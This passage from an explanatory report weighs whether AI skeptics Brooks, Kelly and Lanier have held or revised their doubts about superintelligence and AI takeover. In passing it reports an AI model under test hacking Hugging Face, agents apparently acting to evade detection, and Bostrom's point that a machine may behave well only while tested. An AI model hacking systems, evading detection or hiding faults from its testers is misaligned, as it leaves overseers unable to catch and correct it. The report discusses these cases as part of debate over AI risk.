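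That is a good reason to distrust a curve drawn through AI's successes up to 2017, but it doesn't show when a real trend will end. Brooks's own history of Moore's law shows how hard that is to predict. In 1965, Gordon Moore extrapolated ten years ahead from four data points, and the growth continued for forty years beyond that. Brooks has held to his doubt about AI. Meriwether-Hocker (2025), a blogger summarising Brooks's interview with the technology writer Om Malik, reports that Brooks questions whether simply scaling up current methods will produce AGI.

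Under the Hollywood heading, Brooks argued that people will deal with less troublesome machines long before anyone builds a superintelligence that wants to be rid of them. Arrogant and unpleasant machines will come first, then quite annoying ones, then "the really grumpy machines", and then machines somewhat less intelligent and belligerent than the superintelligence. People will live with each kind in turn and adjust both the machines and their surroundings. He allowed that there might be challenges, but thought they would not come as suddenly as people feared.

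The order is plausible, but it is comforting only if the stages are far enough apart for people to learn from each one and if an early machine's faults are visible. Bostrom disputed both assumptions. He argued that progress could speed up suddenly near the human level, and that a machine could behave well during testing despite its faults.

Brooks can claim some support from an unlikely source for his view that belligerent machines would arrive before superintelligent ones. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026) describes how a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which appears to fit that order. The same report says that AI agents have acted in ways that appear designed to evade detection, which weakens the assumption that faults will be visible. Brooks does not return to the grumpy machines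 in his March 2023 essay on LLMs or his August 2026 post, so there is no later statement to assess.

### "Calm down people"

On New Year's Day 2023, a month after ChatGPT appeared, Brooks wrote that super-powerful AI was not imminent and that AI was not about to end the world. In March, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he said in *What Will Transformers Transform?* that he stood by this and gave his reasons.

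Brooks says a language model like ChatGPT only tracks how words go together in text. It "cannot reason, and it has no model of the world", he says. He borrowed an example from the economist Gary Smith, in which someone told ChatGPT that a table hadn't fitted in a car because it was too small, and asked what was too small. ChatGPT answered that the table was. When asked whether a smaller car would help, it wrote a paragraph agreeing that it might.

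But Brooks also asked whether he was wrong. He listed some 25 earlier techniques and programs, from the search algorithms of the 1960s to AlphaGo, that had each persuaded people that human-level AI was close. Discounting the hype had been right every time. He wondered whether he was now just matching a pattern, "a grumpy old guy who thinks he's seen it all", and answered, "Perhaps." This is the most open-minded passage he has published on the subject since ChatGPT.

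He conceded a little more that May in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. In *Just Calm Down About GPT-4 Already*, he told Zorpette that language models were "a little surprising" and mostly revealed how much of human language is rote. He agreed that they did not make AGI possible within a decade or so. He also said that LLMs are good at "saying what an answer should sound like", which is different from getting it right. Futurism highlighted this description in its own story, and he has used versions of it ever since.

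Brooks has held this view for three years, and in January 2026 he put it almost the same way. He wrote that the underlying mechanism gives something that sounds like an answer rather than answering the question directly. In his view, it has learned which words are likely but no facts about the world. Lawyers who let LLMs write their briefs, for example, have found that the precedents sounded right but didn't exist.

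Brooks's explanation accurately describes the first stage of training, but it is a weaker argument about what LLMs can do than it looks. To anyone who checks, the answer that sounds most right for a multiplication problem is the correct product. A system that predicts text well enough must therefore get many things right, whatever the process is called. In later training, developers also sometimes reward the models for answers that a computer can verify. An LLM can still invent a court case when it has no real one to offer, but how often this happens has to be measured and can't be worked out from Brooks's explanation of the mechanism.

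Brooks said little that was new in 2024. That June, the retired IBM executive Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2024) wrote up a keynote in which Brooks went through the seven sins again, with the list unchanged. The same month, Brooks told TechCrunch (2024) that he wasn't adding language models to his warehouse robots because talking to them would only slow things down. With 10,000 orders to ship in two hours, he said, the robots need data from the warehouse software and a good optimizer. The technology newsletter OODA Loop quoted a disclaimer he made in the same period, "I'm not saying LLMs are not important".

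By January 2025, Brooks was listing things that the world was "not on the verge of", including the end of coding as a job and AI programs replacing scientists (reproduced in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

### Boxing in

Brooks posted his one formal prediction about LLMs on Bluesky in March 2025 and repeated it on his blog three weeks later. He predicted that from 2026 to 2035, LLMs that can explain which data led to which outputs will be the key to using LLMs without annoyance, danger or stupidity. He also predicted that developers will surround LLMs with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in". He said nobody had yet invented that mechanism for most applications, and he expects the arms races to be over it.

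Brooks uses "boxing in" an LLM mostly to mean something like quality control, whereas some writers on AI safety use "boxing" to mean stopping an AI from escaping. A boxed-in LLM has machinery around it that limits what it can say and do, or that lets somebody check the result. He cites the links that Google's Gemini now attaches to its claims. He also noticed advertisements on San Francisco buses for a company that sells guardrails, with AI drawn as a little devil in need of discipline.

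Brooks (2021) argued in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI* that just about every successful deployment of AI either had a person somewhere in the loop or could fail without doing much harm. In March 2023 he applied this to language models and made nine predictions for the years to 2030. One was that any reliable application would have to be "super-boxed in", which would severely limit its creativity. The 2025 version of this prediction doesn't mention that limit, and it relies more on machinery and less on the person. He hasn't withdrawn either point, so his view is best classified as *held*.

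Brooks has given ground on coding. When he first used ChatGPT, he wanted to move a compiler he had worked on for over thirty years to Apple's new M1 chips, and it gave him confident instructions that didn't work. His two accounts of the failure differ. In 2023 he said the instructions were perfect for his old Mac but wrong for the new one, while in 2026 he said they named library calls that had never existed. Even in 2023, he accepted that unreliable advice could be better than none if a smart person was reading it, and he predicted that software would become easier to build. In January 2026 he wrote that coding assistants had evolved rapidly over the past year or so and no longer caused programmers that sort of trouble. He called this real progress in a "high impact, but narrow use field".

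Brooks credits the progress in language models to boxing them in. "More training doesn't make things better necessarily," he wrote, and he cited coding assistants as a great example of boxing in that does. Tools that run the code and report errors do help, but developers also gave these models a lot of extra training on programming problems, so the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

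The concession also bears on a claim Brooks made in 2017 to show how far away self-improving AI was. He wrote that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class, which was true at the time. He doesn't now revisit that comparison or say that coding assistants understand code, but a tool that experienced programmers rely on has passed any test a teacher would set for a beginner. Brooks has narrowed his claim about machines and code while keeping the conclusion it supported, that AI is nowhere near taking over research.

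Brooks has not changed his view on robots. Another of his nine predictions was that no viable robotics application would use the serious power of these models in any meaningful way before 2030. He wrote that a robot taking orders from a GPT would be like a person hearing Klingon with no idea what the sounds referred to. A reader answered that language models grounded in vision were the most likely route to general-purpose robots. Brooks replied that he wrote his posts to educate people who fall for hype, which barely addressed the point. In *The Myth Buster*, an interview with Marcus Weldon for *Newsweek*, he called LLMs "bullshitters until we can ground them in reality", and grounding them is what the reader had proposed.

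### Four time scales

On 1 August 2026 Brooks published his most general statement about the speed of technology, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He thinks people go wrong by jumping between four processes that run at very different speeds:

- A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. A gold rush often follows, with a major refinement every six months or so.
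- Hype can take an idea from obscurity to the daily business press almost at once.
- Deployment at scale takes twenty years or more, even for software.
- Reshaping the world's economy takes more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale.

Brooks counts sixty years of research behind LLMs, including models of the neuron in 1943 and 1960 and the success of deep learning in 2012. He cites Linux, the free operating system begun in 1991, as an example of deployment. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft didn't adopt it until 2012. His examples for the economy go back to sailing ships and domesticated animals.

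Much of this repeats the seventh sin of 2017, and *Deployment at scale takes decades* (2025) had already made the point with one of his own research contributions, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. But his claim is now stronger. In 2017 he blamed slow deployment mainly on hardware. The US Air Force was still flying B-52s from the early 1960s, and new factories ran on controllers that imitated electrical relays, while web companies could release new features almost hourly because copying code costs almost nothing. Now he says that software is slow to deploy too, because businesses don't want to change how they work.

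Brooks is also more certain than he was in 2023. When a commenter asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, perhaps ten years instead of twenty to fifty, Brooks replied, "You are wrong." He called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different" and compared it to believing that one will be alive when Jesus returns. In March 2023, he had answered "Perhaps" when he asked himself nearly the same question.

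Brooks's four time scales deserve respect as a forecast about jobs and offices, but they have less to do with superintelligence than his tone suggests. An intelligence explosion wouldn't have to wait for businesses to reorganise, because it could begin with AI systems that one company used on its own research. Only the first time scale bears on that possibility, and people did all the research in every example Brooks gives for it. The dispute is over whether that time scale would still be ten to twenty years if machines did a large part of the work, and pointing out that earlier enthusiasts were wrong doesn't settle it.

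### Does a superintelligence need a body?

Brooks still uses his 1991 definitions of situated machines, which respond directly to the world, and embodied ones, which exchange forces with it, so this view is clearly *held*. He adds that a situated robot doesn't deal with abstract descriptions. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers is neither situated nor embodied, and the robot with the talking face is only situated. His example of a machine that is both is the Carter, a warehouse robot his company makes. It moves around people and vehicles without hitting them, responds safely if somebody grabs it, and lets a person steer it with a light touch however heavy the load.

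He doesn't say where an LLM belongs. A chatbot answering a single question looks a lot like the divisor program. An agent is harder to place, because it runs a command on a computer network, reads the result, and chooses its next command accordingly. It seems to be situated without being embodied, like the talking face. Brooks might object that it deals only in text, an abstract description of the world, but for a program breaking into a server, the server's replies are the world as it is at that moment.

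A lack of embodiment would limit what a superintelligence could do physically by itself, but not what it could do through computers, money or persuasion. The limit matters for extinction, because a machine that got rid of people would need robots to run the power stations and mend the data centers, and if Brooks is right about robot hands, they won't be able to do that for a long time. Some other fears also depend on robots. The MIT professor Max Tegmark told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was well above 50 per cent, given an unfettered race to build "billions of superintelligent robots". Brooks's doubts about dexterity are relevant to that scenario. They have little force against the complaint of the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, in the same report, that the companies can't control the AI systems they have today, because that problem doesn't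 depend on robot hands.

### Danger without understanding

The strongest objection to Brooks is that he keeps addressing whether machines understand, when the question is whether they are dangerous. A system might do enormous harm without a human-like understanding of the world if it were good enough at achieving its goals.

Brooks accepts that machines can be dangerous without being clever, but he rejects the step from there to catastrophe. In March 2023 he predicted a lot of damaging misuse of language models, including deliberate misinformation on an incredible scale. He thought the models were most dangerous when the people relying on them don't know they need to check the output. He also warns people to keep away from walking humanoid robots, which can injure someone just by falling over.

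His fullest reply is from 2017, to an unnamed author who had described a machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paper clips. Brooks said no such program could ever exist, because anything smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set it would also understand the trouble it was causing them. That is a fair objection to the author, who had called the machine's decisions "just plain dumb". It doesn't answer Bostrom, who thinks the machine may understand the trouble and have no reason to care.

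Brooks gave two other answers in the same essay. The first was that people lived with horses for thousands of years without ever needing a theorem about them, even though horses have desires of their own and more than human strength. But people could manage horses because people were cleverer, and the worry about superintelligence is that it would be cleverer than us. His second answer was that a paper-clip machine would have to take over factories, where changing anything takes weeks of work by consultants and tradespeople, so there would be people "worrying about physical wiring for decades to come". That is a real obstacle to seizing the world's steel, but it would not have protected Hugging Face, where both the attacker and the target were software.

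Brooks has not changed his view on timing. In March 2023 he still did not think the catastrophe he had called a fantasy in 2017 was imminent, so that claim is *held*. The August 2026 post doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence. It mentions AI agents once, as an example of hype, because they dominate the advertisements on San Francisco's buses.

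## Does Kevin Kelly still think superhuman AI is a myth?

Kelly still mostly thinks superhuman AI is a myth. He expects many different artificial minds, with no single one superior to people. But he is less sure of his reasons than he was in 2017, and he now says that language models far exceed people in book knowledge. Unlike Brooks, whose doubts are mainly about timing, Kelly mainly objects that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, which would make the timing irrelevant if he is right.

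On 25 April 2017, Kelly published "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" in the online magazine *Backchannel*. Audiences at his talks kept asking whether AI would take their jobs and drive humanity extinct, and he noted that some of the smartest people alive, including Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates, took the idea seriously. Kelly argued that this scenario rests on five assumptions that have no evidence behind them, and he countered them with five "heresies".

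| Assumption he attacked | His counter-claim | Concept or fact? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless | Mostly concept | One measure that predicts how well animals, people and machines do at most mental tasks |
| We will make AI general-purpose, like our own minds | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either | Concept for people, fact for AIs | One system that matches the best specialised programs in most subjects |
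| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit the emulation of human thought in other media | Fact | A silicon mind that thinks much as people do, at a similar speed and cost |
| Intelligence can expand without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite | Fact | No observation could rule out a limit, but machines far above people would show that it isn't close |
| Exploding superintelligence can solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress | Fact | Experimental science that advances as fast as machines can think |

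### One dimension or many?

Kelly objected to a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that put small animals at one end and geniuses near the other, as if intelligence could be measured on a single scale, like loudness. He compared it to the old picture of evolution as a ladder. He argued that cockroaches are as highly evolved as people, because every living species has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, and that a better diagram would put both on the rim of a disk. He also challenged anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but is not very intelligent in most other ways.

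All of that can be true without making "smarter than humans" meaningless. Write each mind as a list of scores, one for each kind of thinking:

A = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ) and B = (b₁, b₂, …, bₙ)

Most pairs of lists have no obvious ranking, because each mind scores higher on some entries. But if A scores higher than B on every entry, A ranks higher whatever weight each entry gets. This kind of ranking, which mathematicians call a partial order, doesn't require a single scale. Bostrom defines superintelligence in roughly this way, as an intellect that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Superintelligence*, 2026).

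So Kelly's case depends on his prediction that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions but "no one entity will do all we do better". He points out that after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. That's true, but a mind can lose control of its future without being worse at everything. *Superintelligence is already here, today* observes that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory and game theory. The gorilla on Kelly's list may also have talents of its own, but its survival still depends on what people decide. Bostrom's argument depends on the abilities that win control, such as research, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. It also isn't clear what counts as "one entity" when a language model can use a calculator or a chess program.

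Kelly repeated the claim after ChatGPT, with a new metaphor. In a 2025 interview (Every's *Transcript*), he told host Dan Shipper that intelligence is probably a compound, like salt, and that AI companies are making some kind of salt without knowing what is in it. He called people an "edge species", off to one side in the space of possible minds. For *The Periodic Table of Cognition*, a post on his blog, The Technium, he had ChatGPT 5 Pro draw up 49 candidate ingredients of intelligence, from sensing to theory of mind. He wrote that intelligence is clearly "compounded along multiple dimensions", but added that everyone's theory of intelligence, including his own, would turn out profoundly wrong. (The post is undated, but he refers back to it in March 2026.)

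On 17 August 2026, in *Without a theory of intelligence* on The Technium, Kelly listed whether intelligence has one dimension or many among the things nobody knows about it. "We don't know that either," he wrote. In 2017 he had stated flatly that intelligence isn't a single dimension, and had called "smarter than humans" "meaningless" for that reason. In the 2026 post he also asks whether today's language models are 1 per cent or 90 per cent of the way to what a graphics chip could physically do, which makes sense only if there is some quantity to take a percentage of.

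He also now compares how smart humans and AI are, a comparison he once ruled out. In March 2026 he wrote that human workers keep their jobs because they can learn, "even if not as smart" as AI agents. He may just be using ordinary speech, but the difficulty of writing about AI for long without calling something smarter than something else is a reason to doubt that "smarter than" is an empty phrase.

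Kelly has narrowed his claim, but he still expects thousands of kinds of mind and has never said that his 2017 argument was wrong. Others still defend the stronger version. In *Complementary Intelligence*, Togelius (2026) calls it "actively harmful" to talk about a single-dimensional intelligence that people or machines can have more of.

### General-purpose minds

In 2017, Kelly compared a general-purpose mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs only passably. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a "do everything" mind would perform worse than specialized minds at each task. In his view, human minds seem general to us only because we haven't seen the alternatives.

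Whether human minds are "general" hardly affects the danger from AI. Kelly also predicted that AI would not be general, and language models have weakened that prediction. A single LLM can now translate, summarise and judge whether a review is favourable, usually at least as well as the separate programs people used to build for each job. Specialised programs are still better at some tasks (a dedicated chess engine beats any chatbot), so the trade-off is real, but general systems sacrifice much less performance than Kelly expected. In January 2026 the novelist Robin Sloan wrote that "generality has been achieved", and credited the method and scale of language-model training (quoted in Willison, 2026).

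Kelly's own account has moved in the same direction. In March 2026, in The Technium's *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), he proposed that three kinds of cognition together make something like a human intelligence:

- *Knowledge reasoning* comes from absorbing everything people have written. LLMs have it, and Kelly says that it already "greatly exceeds the capabilities of humans".
- *World sense* is a grasp of how physical things behave, including the knowledge that an object doesn't vanish when it is out of sight. Machines have a little of this, enough in his view to make Waymo's cars better drivers than people.
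- *Continuous learning* is the ability to improve from mistakes on the job. Kelly thinks machines lack it almost entirely, and that this is why agents haven't replaced human workers.

Kelly wrote that one LLM can deliver "a whole country of PhD experts", which a Swiss army knife can't do. He overstated the third gap when he said that ChatGPT forgets every correction by the next conversation, since it can save notes. But the gap is real, because saving a note falls far short of learning a trade.

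More importantly, Kelly now divides intelligence into just three parts. In 2017 he wrote of hundreds of dimensions, each with its own limit, which made it hard to say what a machine would have to do to count as superhuman. By his 2026 list, a machine that gained the two missing abilities would have something like a human intelligence, with the third already far beyond any person's. Kelly doesn't draw that conclusion, and expects many hybrids with only the parts they need, since a car, for example, needs little book knowledge. But nothing in his list rules out a company combining all three in one system, and he names continuous learning as the most likely source of the next sudden jump.

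He has been even more generous about AGI, though only in passing. On 31 July 2026, according to RSS Parrot's *The Technium* (2026), which relays posts from his blog, he recommended a profile of the roboticist Hans Moravec and his "correct prediction", made some forty years ago, of AGI in 2028. The same item describes Moravec as "both right and wrong", and a one-line recommendation is weak evidence of Kelly's views. Still, it is odd to call the prediction correct two years early, especially for someone who once said that no AI would be general-purpose. Two and a half weeks later, he was again describing artificial minds built for particular jobs, such as proving theorems or managing the climate.

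Kelly still holds his claim about human minds, but he has narrowed his claim about AI. He grants that machines far surpass people in one broad kind of thinking, though he hasn't said that they will surpass people in general.

### Silicon, and how far intelligence can go

Kelly's third counter-claim starts from the Church–Turing thesis in computer science, which people often take to mean that any general computer can run any thought process. Kelly replied that this equivalence assumes unlimited time and memory. In practice, a simulation might run far too slowly to be useful, so he argued that the only practical way to get very human-like thought is to use very human-like tissue, and that making such tissue would cost more than having a baby.

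Kelly is right about the time and memory, but his argument doesn't show which kind of hardware will be faster. It also doesn't answer Bostrom's concerns, because a superintelligence doesn't have to think like a person. Kelly calls the alienness of AI its chief asset, but Bostrom would consider it a reason to worry about the AI's goals.

Two of Kelly's later remarks are in tension with his 2017 argument. In the 2025 interview, Shipper objected that neural networks behave much the same whatever simple parts they are made of, and Kelly allowed that a basic element of thought "could be agnostic to the actual platform". In August 2026, Kelly noted that the brain runs on about 25 watts and suggested that intelligence might need little energy and that today's giant data centers might be a passing phase. These remarks don't amount to a revision, because neither is about copying *human* thought in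 silicon.

Kelly argued in 2017 that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and he asked why people couldn't already be at the maximum. Bostrom's argument requires only that any limit be far above the human level. Limits can be that distant, since light travels roughly 25 million times faster than the fastest sprinter. Kelly's own examples also show that people aren't at the maximum in everything, since he calls a calculator a genius at math.

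Kelly had a better argument against the idea that AI was already improving exponentially. He had asked experts for evidence, and none had a measure of intelligence that could supply it. (Some abilities have since turned out to be measurable and to double fairly regularly.) The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known believer in a coming "singularity", told him that AI climbs by levels, and that each level takes exponentially more work than the last. Suppose that reaching level *n* takes *b*ⁿ units of effort in total, and that the effort available grows as *e*ᵏᵗ. Then

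*b*ⁿ = *e*ᵏᵗ, so *n* = *kt* / ln *b*

The levels rise in a straight line, which, as Kelly saw, is nearly the opposite of an explosion. But the calculation assumes that the effort comes from outside the AI and grows at a steady rate, whereas the worry is that each new level of AI will add to the effort. A single level may also be a big step. In the same message, Kurzweil said he was still comfortable with 2029 as the date for machines comparable to the human neocortex.

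Early in 2026 Kelly republished an essay from 2006 as The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, with a new note calling the singularity "an ongoing illusion". Its central argument is mathematical. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it:

*e*^(k(t+s)) = *e*^(ks) · *e*^(kt)

Moving the observer forward by *s* years only multiplies everything by a constant, so the steep part always seems to be just ahead. Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was upon him. (Franklin died in 1790, but the point stands.)

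This is a good reply to Kurzweil's charts. It doesn't work against the explosive version of Bostrom's formula, in which improvement gets easier as intelligence rises. If difficulty falls in proportion to intelligence, the solution has the form

*I* = 1 / (*c*(*T* − *t*))

and the curve goes vertical at a date *T* that stays where it is, whoever is looking and whenever they look. A date fixed by the dynamics isn't a mirage. Whether AI follows a curve like that is a question about the world, and the shape of exponentials can't answer it.

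The essay has a second argument that survives better. A mind might be clever enough to imagine a greater one and still unable to build it, or able to build one that then gets stuck. A chimp, Kelly says, is hundreds of times smarter than an ant and can't make anything smarter than itself. We assume that people can start a chain of ever-smarter machines, and we don't know it. (How he arrived at "hundreds of times" without a scale he doesn't explain.)

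A reader of the version on Kelly's newsletter objected that what matters is a sudden reorganisation, which doesn't depend on exponentials. Someone who appears to be Kelly replied, agreeing and admitting that he had confused the singularity with an intelligence explosion. He now thought such a transition could happen "any day now". The concession is limited because Kelly had already written in the essay that people living through a transition wouldn't notice it, any more than cavemen round a fire would have remarked that they had started talking. He expects life over the next hundred years to look ordinary and "certainly not cataclysmic".

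Kelly has *held* his view that intelligence has limits, and he remains as vague as ever about where they are.

### "Thinkism"

The fifth counter-claim is the strongest, and Kelly has been making it since 2008. He calls its target *thinkism*, the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading all the papers and thinking hard. Somebody has to run experiments, which can go only as fast as a cell's metabolism. Simulations help, but they are faster than reality only because they leave things out, and people then have to check them against reality. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

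That last example goes a bit too far, since much smarter physicists might find things that others had missed in data from old colliders. But the general point is sound, and it weakens some large claims. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in late 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". If Kelly is right, such a system would speed up progress in fields that depend on slow experiments by much less than a thousandfold.

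Mathematics is the clearest exception, because a proof doesn't require physical experiments. According to the same report, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's Claude model, believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in the field, although nobody had verified the proof.

AI research is an important exception. In 2017 Kelly argued that intelligence couldn't be improved by thought alone either, because inventing new minds takes experiments, data, and trial and error. But in August 2026 he wrote that AI will let researchers run "endless experiments on whole and partial minds", taking artificial minds apart and altering them in ways that nobody could try on a person. He meant this as good news for the study of the brain, but it also means that research on minds doesn't have to wait for cells to grow. Such experiments still take time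 and money (he mentions a $100 million training run), so thinkism remains a mistake even here. But their pace is limited by the supply of computers, which companies can increase by buying more.

Kelly has maintained this claim. In April 2024, he and the writer Robert Wright discussed whether people who fear AI "think too highly of thinking" (Nonzero Newsletter, 2024). In August 2026, he said that a theory of intelligence would have to come from building things. He had always accepted that AI would speed up discovery considerably, so its recent scientific successes don't contradict him. His argument also doesn't rule out the danger of an AI system seizing power with existing science.

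### What he says about extinction

Despite the title of his 2017 essay, Kelly put the chance of superhuman AI above zero. He called it "a remote possible existential threat" and agreed with OpenAI that people should work out how to give AIs values that match ours. He compared the threat to an asteroid strike, and argued that society should pay some people to look for asteroids but shouldn't let the possibility of a strike govern climate policy or city planning.

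Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting craters and tracking orbits, and industrial spending doesn't bring more asteroids. The risk from AI can't be estimated that way, and investment can increase it. Kelly said that nobody had good measures of intelligence, which is a reason to be unsure how probable superhuman AI is, yet he immediately called it "highly unlikely".

Kelly gives no odds of extinction in his posts of March and August 2026. The August post doesn't mention extinction even when it discusses alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what people want, though he is gloomier there than he was in 2017. He says developers are aligning AI by "unscientific trial and error", and he thinks there is a good chance that doing it properly will take a theory of intelligence that doesn't exist yet. Without one, he says, nobody can predict what AI will do, which he calls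 a problem. These concerns could easily introduce a discussion of existential risk, but Kelly moves on to medicine.

On 12 October 2026, Kelly began a post called "Swarm Intelligence" by describing a world fifty years from now in which most AI is invisible, and said he found this likelier than "one huge AI in the sky". This continues his 2017 argument about many minds instead of one god. It answers Bostrom's sixth step, in which a single system pulls so far ahead that nobody can correct it, but a crowd of systems could also become uncontrollable. On his website, in *Over the long term, the future is decided by optimists* (Kelly, 2026), he says he is working on scenarios for a hundred-year future "full of AI" in which he would want to live. These scenarios describe what he hopes for, so they are poor evidence of what he expects. He has said nothing recent about the probability of extinction,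 so this report does not judge whether he has revised or held his 2017 estimate.

### Why Hofstadter changed his mind and Kelly didn't

Douglas Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how a self might arise from self-referring loops of symbols. On 1 April 2000 he ran a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", with Kelly, Kurzweil and Moravec on the panel. Hofstadter found the predictions disturbing and thought they deserved serious scrutiny, but for decades he believed that machines with minds like ours were very far off. As late as June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and a friend had put to GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. It gave serious answers, and he concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about.

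In a mid-2023 podcast interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected human-level AI to take hundreds of years, if it came at all, but now thought machines might soon eclipse people, which he found frightening and depressing. One reason for the change was that AI had succeeded at chess, then Go, then translation, then conversation, each of which he had expected to be harder. The other was that signals in a language model pass through the network in only one direction during the calculation of each word, and he had thought that deep thinking required loops. If a one-way network could do so much, perhaps the human mind was less intricate than he had supposed.

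Douglas Hofstadter despised the technology's prose, but his judgment of where it was heading didn't depend on liking what it wrote. In July 2023 he wrote in *The Atlantic* that GPT-4's attempt to explain in his voice why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* was hollow and nothing like him.

The success of deep learning contradicted Hofstadter's theory of mind but confirmed Kelly's. Kelly's book *Out of Control* celebrated systems that grow from the bottom up with no one in charge, as neural networks do. When he reread it in 2026, he admitted that deep learning had "worked much better than anyone predicted". Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994* (2026) reports that he takes LLMs as proof of his thesis.

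Kelly also had little to retract from his 2017 essay. He had already said that AIs would beat people in many dimensions and think in ways that no animal does, so he could count an astonishing new ability as one more dimension. Hofstadter could shorten his estimate of hundreds of years, but Kelly's claim about dimensions included no timeline to revise. Most of his revisions since then have been passing remarks in posts about other subjects.

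Hofstadter and Kelly also disagree about what it would mean for AI to surpass us. Hofstadter told Kim that AI might soon be as far beyond our understanding as we are beyond a cockroach's. In 2017, Kelly argued that there is no evolutionary ladder, because a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He is right about evolution, but Hofstadter was talking about understanding, and people plainly understand more than cockroaches do.

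## What does Jaron Lanier mean by "there is no A.I."?

Lanier means that "artificial intelligence" is a story people tell about software, which really combines what many people have written, drawn and said. He isn't claiming that the programs don't work. Unlike Kelly, who objects to ranking minds, Lanier objects to counting the program as a mind at all. The two also disagreed in 2000, when Lanier named Kelly among the writers who treated reality as one big computer program running Darwin's algorithm.

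### The judge who got dumber

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) set out six beliefs that he thought many of his colleagues shared, which he called "cybernetic totalism". The first is that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality, and the last is that computers will overwhelm people, perhaps around 2020. *Wired* ran the manifesto in December 2000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jaron Lanier*. Ray Kurzweil, one of his targets, replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that he agreed with at least one of Lanier's objections, the one to people who think subjective experience doesn't exist or doesn't matter.

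Lanier's best argument is that a machine can pass the Turing test either because it has become smarter or because the judge has become dumber. He thought people became dumber in this way every day. For example, Americans borrowed money they didn't need because they knew a crude credit-rating program would score them higher for it, and then everybody trusted the score. People who believe a program is intelligent are more willing to put up with its flaws, so the belief lets engineers get away with bad software.

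Lanier still held this view in May 2023, when he repeated the point about the judge to the British website UnHerd. The point works well against claims that rest on an impression, such as the claim that a chatbot seems conscious, but it is weak against claims that can be checked without one. A computer can check a formal proof, for example, and whether a program has broken into a server doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the program.

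In the manifesto, Lanier also predicted that computers would not become "superintelligent, virtuoso engineers" if the last half-century of software was any guide to the next. To take over, computers would need software that could design its own successor, and he saw no evidence that people could write it. Faster chips wouldn't be enough, because doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. His laptop of ten years earlier had indexed its files in about an hour, while the much faster one he owned in 2000 needed all night. Programs now write a good deal of working code, as even Brooks grants, so the earlier half-century was a poor guide. Lanier didn't mention the forecast to UnHerd, so his comments there don't show whether he still believes it.

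### The translators behind the curtain

In 2000 Lanier called the whole enterprise of AI an intellectual mistake that kept producing badly designed software. By 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, he had narrowed his claim. In *The Myth Of AI*, a talk for the website Edge, Lanier (2014) said that he loved the algorithms and that it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning. He blamed the damage on the mythology around the algorithms. The slogan also predates ChatGPT. America, a Jesuit magazine, quotes his book *Ten Arguments for Deleting Your Social Media Accounts Right Now* (2018) as calling AI "nothing but a story we tell about our code", and adds that this is an exaggeration.

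Lanier's main example in 2014 was translation. Researchers tried for decades to reduce it to a compact set of rules and failed. In the 1990s, IBM and others succeeded by matching new documents, phrase by phrase, against a huge collection of human translations. Slang and news change daily, so companies keep collecting fresh examples from millions of translators without their knowledge and without paying them. The companies then give the service a name and a face, and customers see a clever machine. Lanier compared this to a religion whose priests benefit from the pyramids they tell people to build for a god.

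Some people answer that the translators get free services in return. Lanier replied that free services are like a musician's pay from gigs, which stops when the musician falls ill. People invented savings, property and employment because they can't work every day.

Lanier also worried about recommendation engines. If people mostly choose from what a program suggests, their choices show how well the suggestions work on them, not what they would have chosen by themselves, so nobody can separate measurement from manipulation. He expected "a rise of nonsense", which he contrasted with the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films.

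### The New Yorker essay, step by step

"My attitude is that there is no AI," wrote Lanier (2023), in *Oy, A.I*, an essay for *Tablet* that appeared less than two months after ChatGPT. (He also observed that the next word he was most likely to write was "calabash".) *The New Yorker* published the longer version on 20 April. Longreads' *There Is No A.I* (2023) quotes its central advice, which is to think of AI as "a tool, not a creature". Lanier went through the reasoning with UnHerd the following month:

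1. Programs like GPT are giant mash-ups of things people have made. Asked for a picture that crosses London with another city, the program combines features that it uses to recognise pictures of each.
2. People can call the result a new intelligence or a new kind of collaboration. No experiment will settle which is right, because nobody can prove that anyone else, human or machine, has an inner life.
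3. So people should choose the description that has better consequences.
4. People who think they are facing an alien mind can't say what to regulate or what counts as harm. People who think they are facing a collaboration can ask who contributed what.
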